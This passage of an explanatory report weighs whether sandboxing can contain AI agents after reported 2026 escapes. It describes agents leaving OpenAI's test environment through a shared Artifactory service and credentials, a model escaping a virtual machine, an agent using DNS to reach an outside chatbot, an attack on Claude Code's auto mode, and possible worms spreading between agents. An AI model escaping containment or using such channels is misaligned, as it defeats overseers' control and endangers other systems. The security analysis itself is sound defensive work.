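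Nearly all of those scores come from documentation, which may be wrong or out of date, as with Anthropic's description of Cowork's file access. In the TechRadar article, the chief executive of the software company Coder points out two more gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agents and replacing their credentials. It also scores the quality of logs but not how quickly an alert reaches a person.

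The strength score also describes the type of mechanism more than how hard it is to break. A microVM gets a 4, and an ordinary virtual machine presumably would too, although GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from only one of them. Combining the best scores can also mislead, because a strict network filter on shell commands would make the whole network layer look strong even though it gives no protection against an MCP server that runs outside it.

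TechRadar's article tries to score OpenAI's test environment from early public statements but finds too little information to score several layers. It gives the network layer a 2, which meets the taxonomy's threshold for data theft, even though the agents escaped through that layer. It gives credentials a 0 or 1, so the environment as a whole would still have failed the rule. The taxonomy helps identify missing or weak layers, but a high score should not replace an attempt to break the sandbox.

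### Can sandboxing suffice?

Security specialists disagree about what the escapes of 2026 imply for more capable models. Some mainly blame poor configuration. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such escapes could happen and did not take basic precautions.

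There is good evidence about July 2026, when OpenAI's sandboxes shared a credential and its staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. However, those mistakes do not show that a properly configured environment would hold against a stronger model.

Others expect capable models to find flaws in any useful sandbox. Trail of Bits argues that a virtual machine must share some things with its host because people want to give the agent network access, move files in and out, and see its screen. Each of these needs code that an agent can attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, concluded, "It won't work". His conclusion goes further than the experiment, which defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine but not Firecracker.

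Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker or something similar, along with fewer privileges, active monitoring, shorter runs and a fresh environment each time. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, also favors stronger sandboxes. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he describes research on new software and hardware that would make escapes harder.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, takes a position between the two. It argues that known controls would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need more investment as agents improve. This position fits the evidence best, because removing the shared service would have closed the route the agents used, but the virtual-machine experiment shows that some escapes do not require a configuration mistake.

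Doubts about sandboxes don't justify relying on a monitor instead. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, and that Rehberger says the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison and Rehberger both conclude that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

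Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, weighs the arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Green criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, which supports the case against its configuration. But Green also reports that in September OpenAI paused training of an internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Artifactory and DNS are both ordinary services that provided a way out of the sandbox.

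Green also worries about what agents pass to each other, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents would provide everything needed for a worm, an attack that spreads itself from one system to the next. Green had not seen one outside research. Such a worm could spread while every agent stayed inside its sandbox, because each would be using a channel it needs for its work. Testing one sandbox at a time would not reveal this, so developers also need to test groups of agents that can exchange messages.
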